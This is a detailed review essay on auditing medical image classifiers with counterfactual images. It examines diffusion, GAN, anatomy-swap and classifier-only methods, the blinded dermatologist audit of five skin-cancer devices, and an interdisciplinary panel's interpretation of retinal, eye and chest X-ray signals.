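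DeGrave and colleagues ran into this problem when some malignant versions had darker skin around the lesion. The cause could have been a darker skin tone, dimmer lighting or a different camera exposure, and the images couldn't show which. All three would be worrying, but they need different tests and probably different remedies.

Another option is to choose the attribute first. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, used 250 X-rays with a named finding and 250 without it to calculate a direction inside an image-reconstruction network. Moving an X-ray along the direction for an enlarged heart made the heart bigger, but for small findings, such as nodules, the images often showed no meaningful change. Naming the finding doesn't solve the entanglement problem either, since the direction may include any other difference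 between the two groups of patients.

### Diffusion models and the retinal study

Diffusion models are a newer alternative to GANs. During training, software adds noise to real images in many small steps (1,000 in the retinal study), and a network learns to reverse each step. The trained network can then produce new images from pure noise.

*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* uses a diffusion model to make counterfactuals from patients' own retinal images. The method adds noise to an image up to the halfway step, and the model then removes it. At each step of the removal, the classifier's gradient moves the image towards the target class, while a distance penalty keeps it close to the original. The diffusion model keeps the images realistic and is trained separately from the classifier, so in principle one model can serve several classifiers. The procedure took about 1.1 minutes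 per image.

When the researchers used an ordinary classifier's gradients to make a healthy retina look diseased, the new lesions were hardly noticeable. They therefore trained a second, "robust" classifier that tiny pixel changes can't easily fool. Its gradients produced clearly visible lesions, but its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier. Their final method uses the robust classifier's gradient but keeps its direction within a set angle of the ordinary classifier's gradient. This is reasonable for teaching images, one of the uses the researchers suggest, but in an audit, part of what the reader sees comes from a classifier that isn't in the device.

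The distance penalty involves the same compromise as the reconstruction weight in the dermatology audit. The researchers counted how often an altered image failed to change the classifier's decision:

| Direction of the edit | Weak penalty (0.3) | Medium penalty (0.5) | Strong penalty (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding disease to a healthy retina | 0% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Removing disease from an affected retina | 6.0% | 14.0% | 27.0% |

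At 0.2, the lesions disappeared, but the blood vessels changed heavily too. The researchers chose 0.5 by looking at the images.

In the reported results, six ophthalmologists (the methods section lists seven) and four AI researchers tried to spot the generated images. In each of 80 trials, a participant saw three images of the retina, two real and one generated, for up to 20 seconds and had to pick out the generated one. The diffusion method produced the generated image in half the trials. In the other half, it came from an older method that alters the original image directly, without a generative model.

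Participants found the diffusion image 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists found the older method's images 90.4% of the time and the AI researchers 80.6%. Healthy-looking counterfactuals were easier to spot than diseased ones. The study team suggests that the diffusion model smooths the image as it removes lesions and sometimes leaves traces of them. If the smoothing occurs mainly when the model makes an image look healthy, it would not cancel out between the two images in a counterfactual pair.

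In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated images for diabetic retinopathy that needed referral. They were right on 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones, which suggests the added and removed lesions made medical sense. But the confidence interval was wide, and the researchers had picked generated images that more than half the participants in the first test had taken for real. The images were only 224 pixels across, and three of the listed participants had co-written the study.

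The method did less well on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists spotted edited scans more often than chance in all four categories, and correctly identified those edited to look normal 66.7% of the time. The model had filled in the fluid cavities but had not restored the retina's normal thickness.

This failure matters more for an audit than the near-perfect photographs do, because the researchers can't tell whether the diffusion model couldn't change the thickness or the classifier had never used it. Similarly, bleeding into the gel of the eye never appeared in the diseased photographs, perhaps because there were too few examples or the classifier didn't use it. A reader can describe only the changes the method could draw, so a missing attribute is weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use it.

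### Swapping real anatomy between patients

Investigators can avoid generated tissue by transplanting parts of real scans. *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) does this with MRI scans of the heart. Software first outlines the cavity of the left ventricle, the muscle around it, and the cavity of the right ventricle. The user chooses which of these to replace and selects donor scans for which the classifier made the opposite prediction, if necessary from patients of a similar age. The software then lines up the centre of the donor's structure with the centre of the original and copies the donor's pixels across. If the classifier's output changes, the user knows which structure was responsible and doesn't have to work out what changed in the image.

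Guo and colleagues tested the method on a classifier for high blood pressure, using 21 scans with a positive prediction and 79 with a negative one. Swapping every combination of structures between the two groups, in both directions, produced 23,226 images. Replacing more structures changed more predictions, as expected. But replacing the left ventricle's muscle on its own never changed a prediction, even though its thickness is one of the first things clinicians check in severe high blood pressure.

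A paediatric cardiologist who reviewed the method explained that the muscle surrounds the cavity, so changing one without the other is anatomically impossible. The test may therefore have provided no evidence about whether the classifier uses muscle thickness. The classifier was also weak, with an AUC of 0.65, well below the level that Lang and colleagues require.

Before consulting experts, Guo and colleagues ran the outlining software on a sample of the recombined scans, and it found the structures without difficulty. The cardiologist still saw errors that this automatic check had missed, and said of the altered images, "that's not what a real person looks like." However, only two experts reviewed the method, the cardiologist and a data scientist.

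### Counterfactuals from the classifier alone

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to generators in principle because a generator is itself a model that nobody fully understands. A change in the image may therefore reflect how the generator works rather than how the classifier does. The red-dot test showed this kind of error.

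The method trains no additional model. It takes images that the classifier labels as diseased and repeatedly covers parts of each one to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce that label, then stores these sets. Given an image labelled healthy, it finds the most similar diseased image and looks up its stored pixels. It then places a small rectangle on the healthy image and gradually shifts the brightness of the pixels inside it towards the stored values until the label changes. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle. A final step can smooth the edges. The same input always gives the same result, and a clinician can choose where the rectangle goes.

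Kelly and colleagues compared their method with a GAN and a diffusion model on images that classifiers had labelled healthy. They measured the size of each change on a scale of perceptual difference, where 0 means identical. Their method changed the classifier's label for 85% of 560 brain MRI images within a distance of 0.25, and for 67% of 277 skin images within 0.48. Within these limits, it changed more labels than either generator, but when larger changes were allowed, the generators changed more of the skin labels. The GAN also turned different patients' scans into nearly the same picture. However, the researchers trained both generators with default settings, and careful tuning might have improved the results. The skin collection was also small, with 1,250 images compared with 20,260 in the larger of the dermatology audit's two collections.

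The method also gives up realism, which Kelly and colleagues consider unnecessary for an audit. They argue that an auditor should know if a small, medically meaningless patch changes the diagnosis. We agree, but the auditor also needs to learn what the patch has in common with other images that get the same label. The method stores brightness values without their arrangement, so it can't transfer a shape or texture such as an atypical pigment network. It may show that a classifier is fragile at some spot without showing a dermatologist a feature she can name. Kelly and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find the images useful.

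## Independent blinded annotation in the dermatology audit

DeGrave and colleagues had two dermatologists separately describe the differences within hundreds of pairs of altered skin images produced by the generators, then counted their notes. The dermatologists did not know which device or score was associated with each image. A dermatologist who knows which image a device rated malignant is likely to look for signs of cancer in that one. After twenty pairs from the same device, she may also start to expect the same difference in the next.

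The audit appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that December, under the title *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). A revised version in DeGrave's dissertation has the same image counts and scoring rule as the preprint, but its wording of several findings is more cautious.

### Five classifiers, two of them from phone apps

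The generators learn from the gradient of the classifier's score, so the auditors needed each network's weights. Uploading photographs to a device and recording the answers would not have been enough. The developers of some other prominent devices declined to share their weights, which left these five:

| Device | What it is | Source of the weights | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Copy of a well-known academic classifier from 2017 | Published reproduction | Clinical and dermoscopic |
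| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic classifier with a later commercial version | Public release | Clinical |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Installation file | Unknown |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Phone app | Installation file | Unknown |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition | Retraining by the auditors | Dermoscopic |

Clinical images come from ordinary cameras. Dermoscopic images come from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that also makes deeper layers of the skin visible.

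Android apps are distributed as compressed package files, and the packages of both apps contained the complete network in a format meant for phones. The researchers unzipped them, rebuilt the networks in the software library that their own tools used, and compared the outputs with those of the original networks on 1,000 images. The outputs matched exactly for SSCD and had a correlation of 0.99 for Scanoma. This method doesn't work for apps that send the photograph to a company's server, because their packages contain no weights to extract.

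The researchers changed how SSCD prepares a photograph. Users of the app draw a box around the lesion, and the software squeezes the boxed area into a square, whereas the audit cropped the centre of every image. The resulting outputs correlated with the originals at 0.97 or 0.92, depending on how the researchers imitated the app's preparation. The audit therefore describes the network inside the app, and a customer who draws the box badly may get a different result.

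Two of the other devices are also stand-ins. ModelDerm's developers withheld their latest version because they planned to commercialise it, so the version cleared for use in Europe is not the one in the audit. The competition winner combined 90 networks and ran each on eight flipped or rotated copies of the image, so each prediction required 720 evaluations. The auditors trained three networks instead. Their version had an AUC of 0.966 in cross-validation, compared with 0.985 for the original. They did not claim that their findings would hold for the winner.

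Before making any counterfactuals, the researchers tested all five devices on 282 images from Stanford clinics that none of the devices could have trained on. The images show varied skin tones and include uncommon conditions. None of the devices performed satisfactorily, and two were already on people's phones. Roxana Daneshjou told Stanford HAI in 2024 that consumers "really don't know what they're getting at this point."

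### Which pairs reached the dermatologists

The audit considered one clinical task, telling melanomas from benign lesions that resemble them, such as ordinary moles and seborrheic keratoses (wart-like growths). The dermoscopic images came from ISIC, a public archive, and the clinical ones from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection drawn from online dermatology atlases. After the researchers removed other diagnoses and unsuitable pictures, 20,260 ISIC images and 889 Fitzpatrick17k images remained. ISIC has more reliable diagnoses than Fitzpatrick17k, with nearly two-thirds confirmed under the microscope, but it shows mostly light skin, while Fitzpatrick17k covers a wider range of skin tones. Every device processed both dermoscopic and clinical images, even if it had not been trained on both.

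For each reference image, the researchers used the generator to produce two extreme versions, a benign one with a target score of 0.05 and a malignant one with a target score of 0.95. In one published example, Scanoma scored the original photograph 0.82, the benign version 0.08 and the malignant version 0.94.

Two dermatologists then prescreened the pairs that crossed the decision threshold. Each independently checked every image for artefacts, such as blobs resembling water droplets, and either could reject it. A reference image stayed in the study only if its pairs for all five devices passed. This left 92 clinical images, and the researchers used 100 dermoscopic images to have a similar number.

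Because of the last condition, the dermatologists saw the same lesions for every device, so differences in patients' hairiness could not explain why they noted hair more often for one device than for another. But if each device's pair had an 80% chance of passing, independently of the others, the condition would keep only about a third of the reference images. The remaining images may also be unrepresentative, because they show only lesions that all five generators could redraw convincingly. If the generators had trouble with hairy skin, for example, hairy images would have dropped out and the count for hair would be too low.

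### From free text to preset terms

The two readers were Zhuo Ran Cai and Daneshjou, according to the list of contributions. Each was a board-certified dermatologist with six years of experience. They worked independently of each other, but both were co-authors of the study.

The dermatologists viewed each pair in a web browser as image A and image B. They first answered "Which image appears most likely to represent a melanoma?", which let the researchers measure how well each dermatologist agreed with each device. They then listed every attribute that differed and chose a direction for it from a menu: A only, A more than B, B more than A, B only, or "different". The form had separate fields for the lesion, the background skin and anything else, to remind the dermatologists to look beyond the lesion.

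For the first 100 pairs, each reader described the attributes in her own words. The researchers then pooled the descriptions and worked with the two dermatologists to group those that meant the same thing. For instance, "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" both became "prominence of skin grooves/dermatoglyphs". For the remaining pairs, readers could pick these preset terms from a list, which was faster and more uniform, or type a new description if none fitted.

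DeGrave and colleagues wanted medical terms without assuming that the devices use only the features dermatologists use. A checklist of melanoma signs would have been simpler, but it would probably have left out "cooler color temperature" and "prominence of reflection", which are both in the audit's final list for clinical images.

The preset terms may also have influenced the readers. Someone who has just seen "brown spots" in a menu is more likely to look for them. Because the scores combine both stages, they would not show whether readers mentioned an attribute more often after it became a preset.

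Grouping also involves judgement about how finely to divide the terms. The final lists in DeGrave's dissertation contain 45 attributes for dermoscopic images and 67 for clinical ones (one of the 67 looks like a duplicate). The clinical list has separate entries for background skin texture, skin grooves and wrinkles. If each of these had 20 mentions, all in different pairs, the results would show three minor attributes, whereas someone who grouped them all as "texture" would have reported one attribute with 60 mentions. DeGrave acknowledges that other experts might have chosen different groupings.

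### What the readers did not know

Software randomly labelled the two images in each pair A and B. It also shuffled the order of the pairs, mixing the reference images and the five devices. A dermatologist who noted "darker pigment in B" therefore didn't know which device was being examined or whether it had scored B as malignant.

The readers worked in sets of twenty pairs. Each set took about half an hour, or 90 seconds a pair. The 192 reference images and five devices gave 960 pairs, so each reader needed about 24 hours. That is manageable for specialists auditing five devices, and far less than the computing time for the ten generators.

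Blinding could not hide everything from the two dermatologists. Both knew that the images in each pair had been altered to change a device's output, and the published methods mention no decoys, such as pairs altered at random. They could often guess which image the device had scored as malignant, because the devices mostly treated dark pigment as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. Asking about melanoma first may have made this worse by directing their attention to known signs of the disease before they began listing differences.

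### Turning notes into scores

The researchers first removed the images that either reader had marked "unable to assess" because of artefacts, about 4% of the total. They then calculated a score for each combination of device c, attribute a and direction d:

$$\bar{s}_{c,a,d} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_e s_{e,c,a,d,i}}{\sum_i \sum_e 1}$$

Here s is 1 if reader e noted that difference in the pair made from image i, and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the number of readings, so the score is the share of readings in which the reader noted the difference.

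Once the randomisation is undone, "A only" and "A more than B" refer to the benign or the malignant image. The researchers merged "malignant only" with "more in malignant", and did the same on the benign side. An attribute is predominant in one direction if its score there is more than twice its score in the other.

Suppose two readers each examine 100 pairs of images from one device, which makes 200 readings. They note more brown spots in the malignant image in 60 readings, a score of 0.30, and more in the benign image in 20, a score of 0.10. Because 0.30 is more than twice 0.10, brown spots are predominant in the malignant images, and the audit's summary chart would show a square sized for 0.30. If they noted more brown spots in the benign image in 30 readings instead, that score would be 0.15. Because 0.30 is exactly twice 0.15, not more than twice, the chart would list the direction as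 "neither" and use the average of the two scores, 0.225.

The rule keeps small imbalances from looking like findings, but it ignores the number of notes. Three notes against one would pass just as 60 against 20 would, although chance could easily produce three against one. The score is also the same whether each reader wrote 30 notes or one reader wrote all 60. Once an attribute counts as malignant, the summary chart omits the 20 benign-side notes. Some of those notes may have been slips, but others may reflect cases where the effect of brown spots depended on the rest of the picture.

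The researchers ranked all attributes by frequency for each of the five devices, added up each attribute's ranks, and charted the ten attributes with the lowest sums. An attribute ranked third for every device has a sum of 15, while one ranked first for one device and twentieth for the other four has a sum of 81. The chart is therefore good for comparing devices but poor at showing what is peculiar to one of them. The researchers published separate lists for that purpose.

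### What influenced the five devices

The dermatologists noted darker pigmentation of the lesion in most pairs, and it was the most frequent attribute for every device on both kinds of image. It was nearly always associated with the malignant version. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, where darker lesions were associated with the benign version. ModelDerm had been trained only on clinical photographs, so the reversal may result from giving a device a kind of image it wasn't trained on.

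Other lesion attributes were also familiar to dermatologists. The malignant version usually had more colours. It also tended to have atypical pigment networks (irregular meshes of brown lines) in dermoscopic images for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD, and a blue-white veil, most prominently for SIIM-ISIC. Lesion redness counted towards melanoma for some devices and against it for others.

The devices differed more in how they used the surrounding skin. Hair was usually associated with the benign version in dermoscopic images but sometimes with the malignant version in clinical images. More textured skin was associated with the benign version for Scanoma and ModelDerm, but the readers rarely mentioned it for the other three devices. A pink tint over the whole picture made DeepDerm's prediction more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. For SIIM-ISIC, the readers also noted darker images and cooler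 colours overall. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep*, Alex DeGrave calls these "spurious associations" that should not influence a clinical decision.

Photographing a mole under a pinkish lamp could therefore make one device's answer more worrying and another's more reassuring, and no medical reasoning supports both changes. Disagreement about a lesion's redness is less clear-cut, because redness occurs around both melanomas and irritated benign growths.

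Brown spots on the background skin were associated with malignant predictions from some devices and benign predictions from others. The preprint grouped them with attributes that have no established role in diagnosis. In the revised text, DeGrave treats them more favourably, citing later evidence that sun-damaged skin surrounds melanomas more often than benign moles. An attribute that seems to be a shortcut when an audit is published can later turn out to be a weak medical sign.

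The researchers also used counterfactuals to examine individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant, partly because of its dark pigment and atypical network. The dermatologists on the team found the lesion suspicious for the same reasons and would have biopsied it. ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and the counterfactual image that it classified as malignant had lighter pigment, more redness and less hair on the surrounding skin. This mistake is harder to excuse because a dermatologist would expect darker pigment to make a lesion look more suspicious.

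Experts can also change their interpretation of an image. The preprint describes the added redness in the ModelDerm example as closer to the "strawberry pattern" of a different, premalignant lesion. The revised text drops this comparison and says only that the redness doesn't form the pink rim sometimes seen around melanomas. In another example, the preprint describes a lack of "skin grooves or reticulation", while the revised text mentions only a lack of reticulation, a net-like pattern. The images and scores were the same, but developers using the revised descriptions to look for the cause in their training data might search for something different.

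### Why frequent mention does not mean strong influence

The scores don't support a ranking of which attributes matter most to a device, because several other things affect how often a reader mentions an attribute.

How often readers mention an attribute depends partly on how many images it could apply to. Almost any mole can become a little darker, but a blue-white veil is plausible on far fewer. Suppose that darkening a lesion raises a classifier's score by 0.1 and is possible in 90 of 100 images, while adding a veil raises it by 0.5 and is possible in 10. Readers who notice every change will mention pigment up to nine times as often as the veil, even though the veil raises the score five times as much.

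The generator also limits which changes the readers see. DeGrave notes that its design resembles that of CycleGAN, an image-translation network that performs poorly on large changes of shape. Even if a device responded strongly to lesion size, the readers would seldom see the size change.

The number of mentions also depends on what the reader can see. If a device is extremely sensitive to a feature, the generator needs to change that feature only slightly to reach the target score. The reader can easily miss a slight change, so greater sensitivity can lead to fewer mentions of the feature.

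Readers noted the pink tint most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs. But when the researchers shifted the colour of real images by a fixed amount, DeepDerm's output changed the most.

The two dermatologists also differed in how often they mentioned the same attribute, though according to the revised text they usually agreed on whether it had an effect and in which direction. DeGrave concludes that fine comparisons of the frequencies are probably not meaningful. An attribute noted in 60% of pairs is better supported than one noted in 5%, but a difference between 30% and 25% shouldn't influence which problem a developer fixes first.

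### Skin tone, lighting or the camera

Darker background skin was the second most frequent attribute in the clinical images, after darker lesions, and the malignant version consistently had the darker skin. This finding is one of the audit's hardest to interpret, but it could be the most serious for patients, since DeGrave and colleagues cite earlier evidence that dermatology classifiers perform worse on dark skin.

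The dermatologists had used one term for several different changes. In some pairs, the skin darkened only around the edge of the lesion, which in effect made the lesion larger. In others, an area already in shadow became darker. In others still, the skin darkened evenly, and these are the pairs in which skin tone is confounded with lighting and exposure.

A device could respond to skin tone directly and give people with darker skin more false alarms. If it responds to lighting and exposure instead, the same patients might still be worse off, because camera makers have often tuned their products to light skin. Reflections, which the readers also occasionally noted, could add to the problem because a flash may affect pictures of dark skin differently.

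The researchers tried to separate the causes by changing the brightness of the clinical images in three ways: multiplying the colour values, adding a constant to the lightness, and multiplying the lightness in a different colour system. These methods led to considerably different conclusions. Three ways of shifting the colour had given much more consistent results, so the difficulty seems specific to brightness. Even consistent results would have been hard to interpret, because darkening a whole photograph also darkens the mole, and all five devices respond to the mole's pigment. Photographs of the same lesions under several lighting conditions would have isolated the effect of light, but the audit relied on existing collections.

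The preprint pointed out that SIIM-ISIC, the device with the most mentions of darker background skin, was trained only on images of light skin. The revised text leaves this out and says the precise explanation remains unclear. The change seems right, since comparing five devices that differ in many ways can't show that one aspect of the training data was responsible.

### Later studies with parts of the design

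More recent studies have also asked clinicians to examine counterfactual images, but with different procedures. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, three board-certified pathologists independently reviewed sequences of tissue images that changed step by step from an original into a counterfactual. There were 52 sequences for a genetic feature of tumours, 30 for normal versus cancerous colon tissue and 32 for types of lung cancer. For each sequence, the pathologists used a prepared checklist to mark the features they saw in the first and last images.

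A checklist makes the answers easy to compare, but it omits the free-text stage, so the pathologists may have no way to record an unexpected feature such as a staining artefact. The original was also always on the left and the counterfactual on the right, so the pathologists knew which was which. For the study's breast and liver classifiers, two raters qualitatively assessed 16 examples each without a checklist.

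*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) had experts rate, on five-point scales, whether a whole mammogram looked real and whether the tissue inside a marked box looked healthy. Both real and altered mammograms often received only a 2 or 3 for realism. Such ratings are a useful check on the generator, similar in purpose to DeGrave and colleagues' prescreening, but they don't show which features the classifier uses.

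*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) is the closest successor to the 2023 audit in subject matter. It uses named concepts, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no dermatologists to name new features. Unlike the 2023 audit, theirs included a comparison with 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels, which left no real connection between image and melanoma to learn. Some of these classifiers also produced statistically significant results, so the researchers recommend judging an audit's findings by how far they exceed those from such classifiers.

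The same question applies to the dermatologists' notes. If pigment is easy for generators to change, the dermatologists might report darker lesions in many pairs regardless of what the classifier has learned. ModelDerm's reversal on dermoscopic images is some evidence against this explanation, because a generator's tendency to change pigment would not alone explain why the direction changed. A better test would have been to add a sixth classifier trained on shuffled labels and mix its pairs in with the others. Reading 100 extra pairs would have taken each dermatologist two and a half hours at their usual pace.

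## Interdisciplinary panel review of unfamiliar signals

The dermatologists in the 2023 audit examined five devices that assess moles, a task dermatologists do themselves, and most of what changed in the pictures already had a name. Other classifiers predict things that no clinician reads from the image, such as blood sugar from a photograph of the front of the eye or self-reported race from a chest X-ray. In these cases, nobody knows in advance what the signal looks like or whether it has anything to do with the body.

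Classifiers can tell men's retinas from women's with an AUC of about 0.97, but the features responsible are still hard to identify, even with heat maps, according to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* presents heat maps for people with diabetic eye disease, which show an ophthalmologist where to look but not which feature to look for. The maps mostly highlighted the macula, at the centre of the retina, in women's eyes, and the optic disc and the vessels further out in men's.

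Lang and colleagues (*eBioMedicine*, 2024) tried to name unfamiliar signals with a panel that included clinicians, social scientists and engineers. *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes the panel's method in more detail.

### The nine panellists

A radiologist with 18 years of experience reviewed the chest X-rays, and two ophthalmologists, with 9 and 12 years, reviewed the eye images. The other six panelists, who worked on everything, were two machine-learning engineers, a scientist with experience across several medical specialties, a researcher who had studied how people use imaging equipment in clinics, and two social scientists with backgrounds in epidemiology.

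All nine panel members worked at Google, as employees or through a contractor, and Google funded the study. Bennett and colleagues count four of the nine as developers of the method, including one of the ophthalmologists. These developers had some reason to want the method's pictures to be readable.

To take the discussion beyond biology, the team's socio-technical researchers wrote prompts about society and policy, the community, the organisation and the individual. For example, panellists might consider who pays for care, whether some patients have less access to it, the conditions in the scanner room, or how a technician handles the machine.

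### From 5,952 candidates to 15

The pictures came from StylEx, the image generator that changes one attribute at a time. Each generator had 5,952 coordinates that might control an attribute. Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes. They ran StylEx's automatic search on the rest, shifting each coordinate by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, half from each class. They kept a coordinate if shifting it substantially changed the classifier's score in more than about 10% of the images in both classes, or more than about 20% in one class. They adjusted these percentages by hand for each classifier, aiming for roughly ten attributes.

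In all, 42 attributes passed the filter and the panel discussed 15 of them in detail:

| Image | Prediction | AUC | Passed the filter | Discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.873 | 4 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | High blood sugar | 0.702 | 3 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.791 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.939 | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | Smoker | 0.708 | 3 | 1 |
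| Retina | High systolic blood pressure | 0.778 | 4 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormal | 0.969 | 8 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.961 | 9 | 3 |

The classifiers for blood sugar and smoking fall well short of the team's own cutoff of roughly 0.8, so their attributes deserve extra caution.

One expert from each field chose 15 of the 42 attributes for group discussion, because there wasn't time for all of them. The criteria were clarity (is the change visible?), redundancy (do several attributes show the same change in different places?) and realism (does the change look physiologically plausible?). Dropping duplicates is harmless, but selecting for clarity and realism is a problem in a study of unfamiliar signals, because a new sign may well be faint and may not look plausible to someone who has never seen it. The supplement includes expert descriptions of all 42 attributes, but the other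 27 did not get the detailed group discussion that the method depends on.

### How the review worked

Before seeing any medical images, the panellists took a short course on heat maps and on how StylEx finds its attributes. They practised on a classifier that tells cats from dogs, watching animations in which the ears changed shape or colour, or the head changed shape. Some changes in the course were hard to put into words, even for cats and dogs.

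The panellists then reviewed the medical attributes one at a time. For each one, they received five animated images in which the attribute grew and shrank, along with the resulting changes in the prediction and some background on the dataset. The clinicians, working with the engineers, first wrote down in plain language what was changing, such as "eyelid margins become paler", and whether it made medical sense. The social scientists and the equipment researcher read these notes and added their own evidence and questions. Every panellist then reviewed all the notes alone and searched the literature in his or her own field. The group met to discuss each attribute only after these individual reviews.

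The discussion usually ended in agreement, according to Lang and colleagues, but it did not have to. When several explanations remained plausible, the notes included them all.

The panel also sorted its findings into four categories, which Bennett and colleagues illustrate. One was known associations, such as the link between fainter blood vessels on the white of the eye and low haemoglobin, since pallor there is a well-known sign of anaemia. Another was known associations that needed further statistical work, such as wider retinal veins in smokers, because heart disease and diabetes often accompany smoking. The other two categories were novel associations and those with a strong likelihood of confounding, where a third factor is related to both the attribute and the label.

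### Cataract spokes as a positive control

One attribute of the cataract classifier added opaque spokes reaching from the edge of the lens towards its centre. As the spokes grew, the cataract score rose. Ophthalmologists know these spokes as a hallmark of one type of cataract, so Lang and colleagues treat the result as a positive control, a test of whether the method can find a known answer.

Cataract was an easy control because its labels came from ophthalmologists' notes on the patients' original eye photographs, so the spokes were probably part of the reason some photographs got the label. The retinal veins are a better test because clinicians don't use them to determine whether a patient smokes. But both signs already had names, so neither shows how well the panel could interpret an unnamed sign.

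### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

The engineers described one attribute of the haemoglobin classifier as eye make-up. A medical expert on the panel suggested that make-up was a proxy for sex, since women wear more of it and have lower haemoglobin on average. The wider panel then noticed that the change was specifically a thickening of black eyeliner. The socio-technical experts asked whether the effect would appear on darker skin or with other colours of eyeliner, and whether age was also a factor.

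The software provided some support for the first idea. Lang and colleagues had trained this classifier to predict haemoglobin, sex and whether the patient was over 60. When the eyeliner thickened, the predicted chance that the patient was female also rose.

That makes sex a likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out others. The panel proposed running the model on men and women separately to roughly control for make-up use. If eyeliner was still associated with low haemoglobin among women, sex could not be the whole explanation.

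The clinicians also pointed to menstruation, a common cause of anaemia. We doubt that it explains much here, because the median patient in the dataset was almost 58. The general difference between men and women would be enough without it. The clinician had recognised the make-up as a confounder without the panel's help, so here the panel mainly made the description more precise and suggested tests.

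### Corneal arcus and blood sugar

The blood-sugar classifier predicts whether a patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, is 9% or more. One of its attributes thickened the corneal arcus, a pale ring near the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age.

At first, the medical experts saw the change without knowing whether it raised or lowered the score. They reasoned that a thicker arcus suggests an older patient, and that older patients probably have worse control of their diabetes, so they expected the score to rise, but it fell.

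Researchers who had worked with the dataset provided the explanation. All the photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease in Los Angeles County, which refers patients with serious eye disease to other clinics. Those who remain in the programme into old age therefore tend to be the healthier ones. This is survivorship bias, and it can reverse a trend. Suppose a programme has 100 patients aged 50, of whom 30 have high HbA1c, and 100 aged 70, of whom 40 do. If it refers 5 of the 30 and 25 of the 40 elsewhere, 25 of the remaining 95 younger patients (26%) have high HbA1c, but only 15 of the remaining 75 older ones (20%) do.

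The team checked this idea by plotting HbA1c and rates of eye disease against age. The classifier's age prediction also rose as the arcus thickened, which supports the link between arcus and age. The plots could show that older patients in the data had lower HbA1c, but that pattern would also appear if, for instance, the programme had enrolled younger patients with unusually severe diabetes. Comparing patients who left with those who stayed would test the idea more directly.

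Hiding the direction from the clinicians exposed their mistake. If they had known it from the start, they could have found a reason for it and never discovered that their medical reasoning supported the opposite direction. The supplement mentions this precaution only for the arcus, whereas the general procedure showed panellists how the prediction changed.

### Dark chest X-rays

For the classifier that separates normal from abnormal chest X-rays, one attribute changed the exposure of the whole film. The paper is inconsistent about which direction goes with abnormality. The abstract says "underexposure" and the discussion says "low exposure", but the results and the panel's notes describe over-exposed, darker images. Bennett and colleagues also write "overexposure". Over-exposure does make an X-ray film darker, so the results section is probably right, but the journal version still has both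 descriptions. Anyone testing the finding by altering real films would need to know which one is correct.

The radiologist knew from hospital routine that patients who can stand usually go to the radiology room, where the beam passes from back to front (a posteroanterior or PA film). Staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, from front to back (an anteroposterior or AP film). Portable films vary more in quality and are more often over-exposed. A dark film could therefore indicate a sick patient even if the classifier used nothing in the lungs.

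The panel listed other possibilities, including the technician, the hospital site, changes in protocol during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the switch from film to digital equipment. The site is a particular concern because the training images came from five hospital centres in India and from an American collection that deliberately included many abnormal films. If the two sources differed in exposure, the classifier could have learned to tell them apart, much as the COVID-19 classifiers did. Lang and colleagues suggest training separate models for AP and PA films, which would remove differences between the two views but not between the sources.

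The panel could also use an animation to reject an explanation. In the animation for another attribute, the mediastinum, the central part of the chest between the lungs, widened. Portable imaging can also make the mediastinum look wider, but the heart did not widen with it, so the panel thought portable imaging was an unlikely cause.

### Predicting race from a chest X-ray

The race classifier was trained on X-rays of patients at a Boston hospital who had reported their own race. The panel reviewed three of its attributes. The score for Black race rose when the bones stood out more clearly, the upper lungs were smaller, and the collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs.

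Bones that stand out more may be denser, and studies have reported differences in average bone density between racial groups. The panel still declined to conclude that the classifier had found a biological difference, partly because the data contain nothing about nutrition, environmental exposures or other influences on bone. The panel also pointed out that race is a social category, with more genetic variation within racial groups than between them, and that medicine has a long record of presenting the effects of unequal treatment as natural differences.

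The classifier shows that the appearance of bones helps predict the race people wrote on a form, but it can't show why their bones look that way. The panel recorded the association in its notes and left the cause open. The discussion section makes the stronger claim that associations with race do not represent biological phenomena, but these X-rays can't establish that either.

It is also somewhat unclear how much bone density matters to such classifiers. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, the study Lang and colleagues followed in building theirs, found that body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. TechTarget reports that the study's researchers also examined bone density and could not explain the models' performance with it. A feature can still influence a score without being essential if other features carry the same information.

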